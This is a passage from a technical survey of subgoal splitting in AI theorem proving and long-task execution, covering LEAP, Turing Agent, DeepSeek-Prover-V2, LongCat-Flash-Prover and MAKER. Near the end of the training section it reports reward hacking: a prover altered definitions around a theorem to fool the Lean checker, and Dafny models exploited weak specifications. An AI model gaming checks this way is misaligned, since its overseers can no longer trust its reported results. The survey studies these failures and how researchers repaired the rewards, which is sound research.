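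False subgoals are common. Chung and colleagues let their prover establish the negation of a lemma when it finds a counterexample. In up to 16 rounds of revision, it disproved one to four lemmas on each of 292 problems, out of the 672 in PutnamBench. The true number of false lemmas is probably higher, since the prover can also identify a lemma as probably false without disproving it.

One of these problems, from 1971, asks for a proof that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. The blueprint included a lemma stating that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power, f(n) = nᵏ. The prover disproved it with the function that is always 0. In the next round, the model added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules that function out. However, the corrected lemma is not necessarily a useful subgoal. It is at least as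 hard as the original problem, because nᶜ is itself a function of this kind.

A failure to prove a lemma is harder to interpret than a disproof. When the prover in Goedel-Architect runs out of budget, it has to report either that the statement looks wrong or that the proof is too hard, and in the second case it also proposes helper lemmas. On a 1985 problem about polynomials with five distinct integer roots, the prover failed to complete the central lemma but described how to divide it into cases. The next blueprint gave each case its own lemma, and the prover proved all of them.

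Trying to disprove a subgoal can't reveal that it merely restates the goal, because the restatement is true whenever the goal is. Detecting a restatement requires judging whether the subgoal is easier than the goal.

### LEAP

The Lean prover LEAP, whose depth-first search the previous section described, uses a language model to make that judgement. Kung and colleagues have it handle each goal in this order:

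1. For the direct attempt, the model writes an informal argument, translates it into Lean, and revises the result using Lean's error messages.
2. If that fails, the model writes an informal plan that reduces the goal to smaller lemmas.
3. The model turns the plan into a formal sketch.
4. Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas. Only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`.
5. The reviewing model judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal, and a plausible route to a proof.
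6. If the split passes, LEAP adds it to the shared AND/OR graph and begins work on the lemmas.

One of the problems LEAP split in this way asks for a proof that, for any sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ ≠ 0, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. The sketch defines K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and takes a k that is at least 2 and greater than K. If the polynomial did not have fewer than k distinct real roots, it would have exactly k, and one of the lemmas gives k ≤ K in that case. This contradicts the choice of k, so the theorem follows.

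Lean can confirm that argument in a few lines, but nearly all the difficulty is in the lemma that k is at most K. The informal plan explains how to prove it. When the polynomial has k distinct real roots, K is a sum of k non-negative numbers whose product is at least 1, so K is at least k by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The plan gives the reviewer some reason to believe that the lemma can be proved, which the formal sketch alone does not.

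Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 30 Basic and 30 Advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout.

| System | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| LEAP with a tree | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP with a shared graph | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Splitting explains only part of the large difference between the model alone and LEAP. In its 128 attempts, the model never saw Lean's error messages. When Kung and colleagues gave it one attempt and up to 20 revisions based on those messages, it solved 36.6% of the Basic set. The remaining gain comes from planning, splitting, review and extra computation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Giving the model a correct informal proof didn't change its success rate over 128 attempts on either set, which suggests that finding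 the mathematical argument wasn't the main obstacle.

The comparison between the tree and the graph is cleaner, because the rest of the workflow stayed the same. Each branch of the tree has to prove its own lemmas, whereas branches of the graph share them. The model can also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but later steps might. Sharing lemmas let LEAP solve three more problems in the Basic set and five more in the Advanced set. Four of those five were in algebra and number theory, where LEAP with the graph solved every problem. Eight extra problems out of 60 is a substantial gain, although some of that could be normal variation between runs.

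### What the reviewer contributes

Kung and colleagues also tested LEAP without the reviewer on one problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam Competition, which had taken LEAP the longest. LEAP had needed two runs to solve it with the reviewer, but failed in all eight runs without the reviewer.

In one failed attempt, the goal was to prove that two collections of permutations have the same size. The model expanded the definitions, which produced an equivalent lemma. To prove that lemma, it converted the expanded definitions back to the original ones, which produced a subgoal identical to the goal two levels up. Lean accepted both steps because both were valid. The system treated the duplicate as a new goal and repeated the same steps until its budget ran out.

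This is good evidence that a search can get stuck on valid but useless splits, but weak evidence of how much the reviewer helps in general. If the reviewer made no difference and only one of the ten runs was going to succeed, there would still be a one in five chance that it was one of the two runs with the reviewer. The problem was also deliberately chosen as a hard case, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer matters on ordinary problems. A simple program that compares statements could have caught this duplicate, but a model is needed to catch restatements that look different, such as the sketch that changes the sign of n³ − n.

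The reviewer is a learned judge, so it can also reject a good split and cost LEAP a proof.

### Turing Agent

LEAP starts from a human-written formal statement. The system in *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a research paper, with the theorem and its proof in ordinary mathematical language. One agent translates the theorem into Lean, and others build the formal proof.

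Before a proof agent can split a goal, it must prove the parent goal in Lean assuming the subgoals. The system activates the split only after Lean verifies this proof. Several agents can then work on independent subgoals at once, with no risk that their results will fail to combine. The system rechecks each completed branch before using it, and an independent copy of Lean's kernel checks the final proof.

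Chen and colleagues applied Turing Agent to a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal OpenAI model generated and OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 121 manuscripts in theoretical computer science, 22 lacked a complete Lean verification. Chen and colleagues present three cases that Turing Agent completed. The hardest concerns a random process that adds logical conditions, each involving three variables, until no assignment of true and false can satisfy them all. The theorem is that the variance of the number of conditions needed grows no faster than the number of variables. The proof used 108 verified auxiliary claims, built on definitions and lemmas that OpenAI had already formalised.

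Another of the three cases shows that a sensible plan can be unnecessary. Turing Agent drew up eight subgoals for a theorem about matrices, then found that a theorem in OpenAI's library already covered them. It abandoned the plan and worked on connecting the library's definitions to those in the goal. A validity check couldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't compare a split with other ways of reaching the goal.

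The three cases are selected successes, so they show that the method can support long proofs but not how often it does.

### When the formal statement misses the meaning

All these checks take the formal goal as given. If that goal doesn't express what its author meant, a search can split it correctly and prove every part without answering the intended question. For instance, replacing `ℤ` with `ℕ`, the natural numbers, throughout the sketch for n³ − n would leave out the negative integers. Lean would accept the result because the narrower theorem is also true.

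Other mistakes come from conventions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI system translated it into Lean almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. The translation lost the textbook's assumption that the matrices have inverses. This error is easy to miss, and three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

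A mistake of this kind is most serious in the original goal and the definitions it uses. A misstated subgoal may make the search waste time on something false or irrelevant. But if Lean has verified that the subgoal, exactly as written, helps to imply its parent, a proof of it still soundly supports the parent. In Turing Agent, a model compares the main theorem and its definitions with the original text before the proof begins, and the system then keeps them fixed. To save computation, the system reviews a subgoal's meaning only when a proof agent requests it, for example because the subgoal introduces a new concept or has unclear assumptions.

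Translating the main theorem remains difficult. Chen and colleagues tested this step on 143 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers, with one final answer per theorem. They compared Turing Agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, both running on the same models.

| Model | Turing Agent: accepted by Lean | Turing Agent: judged faithful | Claude Code: judged faithful |
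|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.20% | 57.34% | 40.56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.30% | 61.54% | 29.37% |

With either model, more than a third of the theorems ended up with a statement that Lean accepted but that failed the review for meaning. Turing Agent did much better than Claude Code, though the comparison doesn't show which part of Turing Agent's procedure was responsible.

Chen and colleagues' faithfulness figures depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and could be too high or too low depending on which mistakes it makes. The 143 theorems come from *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a stricter test. A program had to prove that the generated statement and an expert-checked reference each implied the other. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 11.2% even with eight attempts at each theorem. This probably understates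 its ability, because the program can fail to find a proof even when two statements are equivalent. Chen and colleagues replaced the test for that reason.

Access to Lean's error messages helps models to write faithful statements, but it also produces more unfaithful ones that Lean accepts. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects with GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks, counting a translation as faithful if two language models gave it at least 9 out of 10:

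| | Without error messages | With error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Lean | 54 | 203 |
| Accepted by Lean and judged faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Accepted by Lean but not judged faithful | 9 | 76 |

The model can keep changing a statement until the errors disappear, and some changes alter its meaning. Most of the rejections were probably justified. When GPT-5.2 also had tools for searching Mathlib and drafting translations, human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors.

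Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes on textbook material. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which translated each statement in a single attempt. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations that Lean had accepted, but a closer review by two other models found real translation errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The result may overstate the new models' ability, because they could have seen the textbooks in training and because Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. It is also weak evidence of how they would do on research papers, which often define concepts that no library contains.

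One way to find a faulty translation is to try to disprove the translated statement. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for geometry, where diagrams often leave conditions unstated. For example, "D lies on BC" might mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, or only between them. The system translated 43 past Olympiad problems into Lean, proved 29 of the resulting statements and found counterexamples to the other 14. After experts corrected those 14, the system proved them all.

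People make the same mistakes. Shen and colleagues also tested the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, which Lean experts had written and checked by hand. Their system proved 12 and disproved two, so no prover could have scored perfectly on that version of the benchmark. But disproving statements finds only the translations that are false. It would miss the version of the n³ − n theorem that leaves out the negative integers, because that version is true.

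## How is a model trained to propose useful splits?

Lean can confirm that a split is valid, but not that it is worth pursuing. The proposer has to judge that, and existing mathematics provides little training data for it. Libraries such as Mathlib contain finished proofs, which show the splits that worked but omit the ones their authors tried and abandoned. A model can therefore train on thousands of proofs without seeing a dead end like "6 divides n² − 1".

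The right split also depends on the solver. To show that 6 divides n³ − n, a strong prover needs no split. A weaker one can finish if the goal is split into divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3, and an even weaker one may need a separate subgoal for each remainder when n is divided by 3.

Researchers have used four main training signals:

| Signal | What earns credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
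| Imitation | Matching a step in an existing proof | Existing proofs omit failed plans, and their authors wrote them without this solver in mind |
| Closing every subgoal | A split whose subgoals the solver can all prove | On hard goals, almost every attempt earns nothing |
| Lemma reward | Each lemma that proves true and useful | Easy lemmas are the cheapest way to earn credit |
| Search successes | Steps in proofs that the search itself found | The model learns only from problems already within reach |

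Models were first trained to imitate existing proofs. *GPT-f*, which Polu and Sutskever introduced in 2020, learned to predict the next proof step from the current state of the proof. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) explains that GPT-f's search ranked each branch by the total log-probability of the steps leading to it. In effect, this ranking favored branches that most resembled the proofs in the model's training data.

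Rewarding a model for proposing useful lemmas requires a definition of "useful". The simplest is that the lemma helps prove the current theorem. According to *DreamProver* (2026), systems that split goals recursively mostly treat each theorem separately and don't reuse lemmas across problems. A proposer in such a system would get no extra credit for a lemma that could also help prove later theorems.

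### Learning from the search's own proofs

Lample and colleagues first trained their prover's network to predict tactics from human proofs, including those of 24,000 theorems in Lean, and then trained it on the prover's own searches. In the main Lean experiments, 200 copies of the prover ran searches while other machines trained the network on the results. The copies switched to the latest version of the network every five minutes.

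The proposer learned the tactics in the best proof from each successful search, which was the proof with the fewest steps or, in Lean, the least computing time. The critic, which predicts whether a goal can be proved, also learned from failed attempts, which human proofs leave out. Its target was 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid ones. For a goal that was still open after many visits, the target was the average value of its most promising tactic.

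| Test | Imitation only | After training on searches |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath test theorems, 32 attempts | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| miniF2F competition problems in Lean, 64 attempts | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Identities practised during training | at most 36% | 91.3% |

Extra attempts don't explain the gain on the identities, because the imitation-only model had about as many.

Which successes the system learned from made a large difference. In a smaller experiment, it proved 78.1% of the identities when it learned from the shortest proof of each solved goal, but only 40.6% when it learned from every proof it had found. The critic's training targets also mattered. When Lample and colleagues labelled all unsolved goals as failures, even though some may have been worth pursuing, the system proved 63.1% of the identities, slightly less than with no critic.

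Choosing tactics is easier to learn than writing a sketch, for which the model has to invent the lemmas itself.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used one model's splits to create training data for another. Their procedure has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans a proof in words and writes a proof sketch in Lean.
2. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, tries to fill the gaps. It can assume the earlier lemmas when proving the later ones.
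3. If the small prover fills every gap in a problem that it couldn't solve whole, the system attaches the complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and keeps the pair as a training example.

This produced only hundreds of examples, but each contained a split that let the small prover solve a problem it couldn't solve without one. The filter also tends to remove sketches that move all the difficulty into one lemma, since the small prover would probably fail on that lemma too.

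The subgoals also served as practice problems. A model learns nothing from a theorem that is too hard for it to prove, but it may be able to prove some of the theorem's lemmas. Ren and colleagues added each lemma to the training problems in two versions, with and without the earlier lemmas as assumptions.

Ren and colleagues then trained a 671-billion-parameter model on this material and continued with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise, and training compared each proof's score with those of the others for the same problem. If all 32 proofs failed, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so the researchers chose difficult problems that the model could sometimes solve.

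The model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure. Early in training, Ren and colleagues therefore penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but give no separate figure for the gain.

The finished model solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts each, and 49 of 658 Putnam problems with 1,024 attempts each. With 32 attempts, it solved 82.4% of miniF2F when it reasoned before writing the proof, compared with 73.8% when it wrote the proof directly. Learning to split may not account for the whole gap, because the reasoning mode also had additional training and produced about nine times as much text.

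Another result suggests that DeepSeek-V3 could already split well. During training, its sketches and the small prover together solved 220 of the 244 miniF2F validation problems, and the finished model added only two more. The main achievement may have been combining splitting and proving in one model. Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks that people can't easily judge, also trains a single model to reproduce what a splitter and a solver achieve together.

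### LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained to translate problems into Lean, write sketches and prove theorems. To generate training data, the system first tries to prove each problem whole, then tries again using Lean's error messages. It writes sketches only for the problems that remain unsolved, so the model also learns from this data when a split is worth trying. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on automatic checks.

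The system tests sketches less strictly than Ren and colleagues did. It keeps a sketch as a training example if Lean accepts it with its gaps unfilled and the theorem is unchanged, so it can keep sketches that contain false lemmas. The model learns to fill in sketches from a separate set of completed proofs.

The Meituan team tested the model with and without sketches, allowing 32 attempts per problem and access to Lean's error messages in both cases:

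| Benchmark | Whole proof | Sketch, then lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 36.1% | 47.3% |
| MathOlympiad-Bench | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| ProverBench | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| miniF2F | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Splitting clearly helps this model, most of all on the Putnam problems. But the same trained model produced both columns, so the table doesn't show how much training improved its sketches.

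The team then let the model split lemmas again, forming a tree. Before working on a lemma, the model judges whether it is provable, and the search can drop branches judged unprovable. The model does this through a prompt, without separate training as a judge. With a larger budget, the tree search raised the PutnamBench score from 31.7% to 41.5% and the other four scores by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of judging from that of repeated splitting.

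### Does the proposer need to know the solver?

The most direct test comes from a simpler field than theorem proving. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn et al., 2026) studied systems that write a short program from examples of its inputs and outputs. In one task, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. It can subtract 2 from every number, keep the positive results and double them. One network, the proposer, predicts the list after the next step, here [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and a second network, the solver, writes the operation that produces it.

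The proposer is usually trained to imitate the intermediate lists from a reference program. This can reward lists that resemble the correct one but aren't useful splits. For example, [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the correct list in three of five places, but no available operation can produce it. An operation that treats each number separately, for instance, can't turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

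Zenkner and colleagues trained the solver first and then froze it. They kept the imitation training for the proposer and added a reward based on the solver's response:

R(subgoal) = log P(reference step | inputs, subgoal)

Here P is the probability that the solver assigns to the next step of the reference program. At each training step, the proposer samples a subgoal, and the system compares the subgoal's reward with that of the proposer's current first choice. For example, if the solver gives the reference step a probability of 0.5 after the sampled subgoal and 0.2 after the first choice, the difference is log 0.5 − log 0.2, or about 0.92. Because the difference is positive, training makes the sampled subgoal more likely. The system calculates the reward without comparing the subgoal to the reference subgoal.

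The baseline was a proposer trained only by imitation, with the same solver, data and search. Zenkner and colleagues also gave the solver the reference subgoals directly, to see how well it could do with them. The results are averages over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 tasks per row:

| Tasks | Imitation only | With solver feedback | Reference subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | 66.5% | 73.6% | 94.7% |
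| Deepcoder, longer programs | 33.3% | 40.7% | 79.8% |
| Lambdabeam | 58.5% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| Lambdabeam, longer programs | 28.5% | 32.5% | 51.3% |

Solver feedback helped in all four settings. It also made the proposer's subgoals less similar to the reference subgoals. On Deepcoder, the share of subgoals that matched the reference fell from 79.2% to 31.7%, while the share that led the solver to the reference step rose from 73.0% to 87.2%.

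A control experiment supports the explanation that the gain comes from choosing better splits. In Robustfill, a set of text-editing tasks, each step must produce the next piece of the output, so the order of the subgoals is fixed. Solver feedback made no difference there, and both proposers solved 94.1% of the standard tasks.

The solver did far better with the reference subgoals (last column of the table) than with those of either proposer, partly because the reference subgoals come from a known solution. With the solver-aware proposer's subgoals, the solver solved an average of 63 of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks and 110 of 2,000 Lambdabeam tasks that it failed with the reference subgoals, almost always with a different program. But most of the room for improvement is in finding subgoals as good as the reference ones, and less is in adapting good subgoals to the solver's quirks.

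The design also makes the result hard to apply to theorem proving. The solver trained with the task's final output in the place where it later received a subgoal, and the system never checks that a step produces its subgoal. A subgoal can therefore work as a hint even if it isn't a real intermediate result. In Lean, however, the solver has to prove each subgoal exactly as stated. An older system, whose solver trained on real subgoals, came close to the solver-aware version on standard Deepcoder tasks, where the difference was not statistically significant, but did worse in the other three settings.

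Training with solver feedback also did better than further imitation training in a small test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model initially solved 56 of 200 tasks. Further imitation training raised that total to 61, while training with solver feedback raised it to 69. This was a single run, and the eight-task gap could be due to chance.

A proposer trained this way fits one solver and needs retraining when the solver changes. Zenkner and colleagues didn't test theirs with a different solver, so it's unclear how specific its splits are to the original one.

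### When training rewards bad splits

A proposer trained only on solver feedback produces strange subgoals. When Zenkner and colleagues removed the imitation training, the share of subgoals matching the reference fell to between 2% and 9%. The solver still recovered many of the reference steps on the training tasks, but the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. The proposer had learned to produce inputs that happened to trigger the right response from the solver on familiar tasks. Imitation keeps the proposer close to the kind of subgoal for which the solver's feedback is informative.

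Rewarding each proved lemma risks encouraging trivial subgoals. A proposer could split the claim that 6 divides n³ − n into "1 divides n³ − n" and the original claim, then collect half the reward without making progress. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 avoids this by giving a reward only when the whole proof succeeds, but this makes the training signal much sparser.

A split can also leave nearly all the work in one part, but an uneven split can still help. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives a sketch of a proof that if 24 divides n + 1, it also divides the sum of the divisors of n. Two of the four lemmas only work out the remainders of n on division by 3 and by 8. The other two, that 3 and 8 each divide the sum, contain the main argument. The split helps because each of these harder lemmas deals with only one of the two numbers. To recognise a split that doesn't help, a system can try the parts on the solver,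 as Ren and colleagues did, or ask a reviewer whether they look easier than the original problem, as LEAP does.

Preventing endless splitting has mostly required limits outside the model. Meituan's system forbids further sketches at a depth of 12 or after five in a row, to stop the model from rewriting the same problem in different forms. LEVER similarly requires a direct proof for goals that take little work to prove or are deep in the tree.

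Training can also teach a model to cheat the checker. About 80 steps into the reinforcement learning of LongCat-Flash-Prover, its success rate suddenly shot up. The reward required Lean to accept the file and the theorem to stay the same, but the model could change the definitions and commands around the theorem. The team added a program that inspects the whole file for such tricks and resumed training from step 80. On 1,024 training problems, the two versions compared as follows:

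| | Accepted by Lean | Valid after full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the flawed reward | 1,003 | 286 |
| Model trained on the repaired reward | 715 | 499 |

The repaired reward produced fewer accepted files but many more real proofs.

Weak problem statements cause similar trouble. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that checks code against a formal specification. The success rate on the first set of tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting specifications that were too weak. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the model revise its work using the checker's feedback, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to a more credible 31.1%.

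### Proposers with no special training

Despite its title, Tan's thesis doesn't use reinforcement learning to train a splitter. Its recursive prover for Lean is a separate experiment with an unmodified model. The full system solved 18 of 26 pilot tasks, against 12 for a model that only repaired its own errors, and on a larger benchmark it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. The system also had search tools and an agent that decided when to revise or abandon a branch, so splitting may account for only part of the gain.

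Prompting an ordinary model to write the splits is one of the field's older ideas. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) prompted a language model to break an informal proof into steps, and stored every verified lemma in a library for later problems. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) concluded that splitting realistic high-level goals was still a significant challenge for language models. A few months later, DeepSeek-V3 was writing proof sketches good enough to train other models.

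More recent systems such as LEAP and LEVER get their strong results from general models alone. Nobody trained these models separately to propose splits, but they have had extensive training in mathematics and programming, where they may well have learned to plan.

Weak models gain less from being asked to split problems. Zenkner and colleagues tested three small language models, with no further training, on their 200 programming tasks. Splitting raised the number of tasks solved from 5 to 15 for one model and from 15 to 20 for another, but lowered it from 14 to 12 for the third.

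Neither Ren and colleagues nor the Meituan team compared trained and untrained proposers on the same prover, so it is unclear how much special training helps when the general model is strong. A prompt can supply some of the knowledge about the solver that Zenkner and colleagues had to train into their model. LEVER's prompt includes examples from earlier runs to guide its cost estimates, and changing those examples takes much less work than retraining a proposer whenever the solver improves.

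## How do errors in the parts affect the whole?

A split succeeds only if all its subgoals do. If a task has n steps and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they are all correct is pⁿ. For a hundred steps that are each correct 99% of the time, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Splitting a problem can still help, because it lets the search catch mistakes in more places. Suppose a goal has ten subgoals, and a model solves each one half the time. If the search can check only the complete solution, all ten must be right in the same attempt, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. If it can check each subgoal separately, it keeps the parts that pass and retries only the others. This takes an average of two attempts per subgoal, or 20 short attempts in total.

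### When some wrong answers pass

Lean rejects every invalid proof, but software tests and learned judges let some wrong answers through. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a subgoal is right, and f the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that pass. If every right answer passes, an attempt has three possible outcomes:

- It is right and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
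- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

The search retries after a failure, so it always stops at one of the first two outcomes. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Retrying makes the search more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, an accepted answer is right 95.2% of the time. If a goal has ten such subgoals, the chance that all ten accepted answers are right is 0.952¹⁰, or about 61%.

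| Attempts allowed per subgoal | False acceptance rate | Search finishes | Result is right, if it finishes | Finishes with a right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 78% | 61% | 48% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| 5 | 0% | 73% | 100% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the whole to be right 99% of the time, the false acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Alternative splits don't remove the limit that false acceptances place on accuracy, because the search tries them only after a rejection, and accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

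The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, all subgoals are equally hard, and all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Real subgoals vary in difficulty, which makes retries riskier than the table shows. Suppose half the subgoals are easy (p = 0.9), half are hard (p = 0.1), and f = 0.05. About 5% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are then wrong. With unlimited retries, this rises to 16%, because the search eventually accepts an answer to every hard subgoal, and 31% of those answers are wrong.

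The formula for the whole also assumes that errors in different subgoals are independent. If they tend to occur in the same runs, the whole is right more often than the formula predicts. If all ten accepted answers were always right or wrong together, the whole would be right 95% of the time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false acceptance in programming. They had models write solutions to short programming tasks, then ran the solutions that passed the standard tests through a much larger set. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

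Weaker models produced more of these false solutions. Some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. The share of false solutions also rose with the number of attempts, because the remaining tasks were the hard ones. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The models are old, but the limit on what retries can achieve applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

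In most settings, combining the parts can also introduce errors. Lean is an exception because its kernel checks that step along with the rest. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares several ways of dividing a tax decision among language-model workers. The two versions that gave workers broad jobs failed in 49 and 56 runs, and two intermediate versions failed in 34 each. The most finely divided version failed in 46, and in 39 of those the first mistake came at the final step, where one worker reconciled all the earlier results. This was a small pilot on one task, but it shows how a finer split can move errors to the final step instead of removing them.

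### MAKER: voting in place of a checker

A system without a checker can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a technique called *self-consistency*. This works if right answers agree and mistakes are scattered across different answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from self-consistency on a set of school mathematics problems.

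*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of a very long task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate drops to zero.

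MAKER has three components:

1. Each model call makes only one move. It receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. The system samples answers to each step until one is k votes ahead of every other.
3. The system discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, because these are signs that the model has become confused. Meyerson and colleagues call this *red-flagging*.

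Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote switched, that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

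pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one vote multiplies the odds of a right decision by 99. At k = 3, the odds are about 970,000 to 1, so a million steps would contain about one error on average, and the chance of completing them all without an error is about 36%. At k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and that chance rises to about 99%.

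The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the system has to vote at each step. If each call made many moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, so the system would need a huge number of samples to get matching votes. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with p = 0.99, a million-step task would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

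Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps. The rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, and small models without reasoning training did about as well as more advanced ones. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B was projected to cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable.

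GPT-4.1 mini made about one error in 1,000 steps when its answers were short. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, so MAKER discarded any answer over 750 tokens. At the short-answer error rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The full run used k = 3 and required more than three million model calls, and every move was correct.

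The errors were not fully independent, though. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. These double errors were much more common when the system kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging reduced them, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than its small effect on the average error rate.

One step in MAKER's run needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model sometimes read one list in reverse. It then treated disk 14 as the top disk on that peg, when it was at the bottom, and moved disk 13 onto it. The wrong votes happened to be split between two answers that made this same illegal move but recorded the new position differently. If the answers had matched, their votes would have counted together against the right answer. A few lines of code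 could have rejected both, since the top disk on that peg was actually disk 2, which is smaller than disk 13.

### What MAKER leaves out

People wrote MAKER's split into the prompt, which has the model alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. MAKER doesn't consider other splits, and it never reverses a move after the vote. In AND/OR terms, it works through one AND node with a million subgoals. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from MAKER's developer, Cognizant, describes the result as executing a known plan and names planning and verification as the next things to work on.

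A short program can also solve the puzzle directly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle to test whether models can follow a plan without making mistakes. MAKER's results are strong evidence that voting can suppress rare, scattered errors over a very long task, but they have little bearing on whether a model can find a good split.

A smaller experiment by the same team did let the model propose the splits. GPT-4.1 mini broke a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining their results, then repeated this on the parts. The system sampled several candidates at each stage and had the model vote on them. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those of two six-digit numbers. It still committed to whichever split won the vote and could not go back to try another.

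### When the most likely answer is wrong

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right one wins 40% of the time with one vote, 23% with a required lead of three, and less than 2% with a lead of ten. A checker that rarely accepts wrong answers would still help, since it could keep rejecting the common wrong answer until the right one appeared. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's voting, which relies on random repetition, from checks that follow fixed logical rules.

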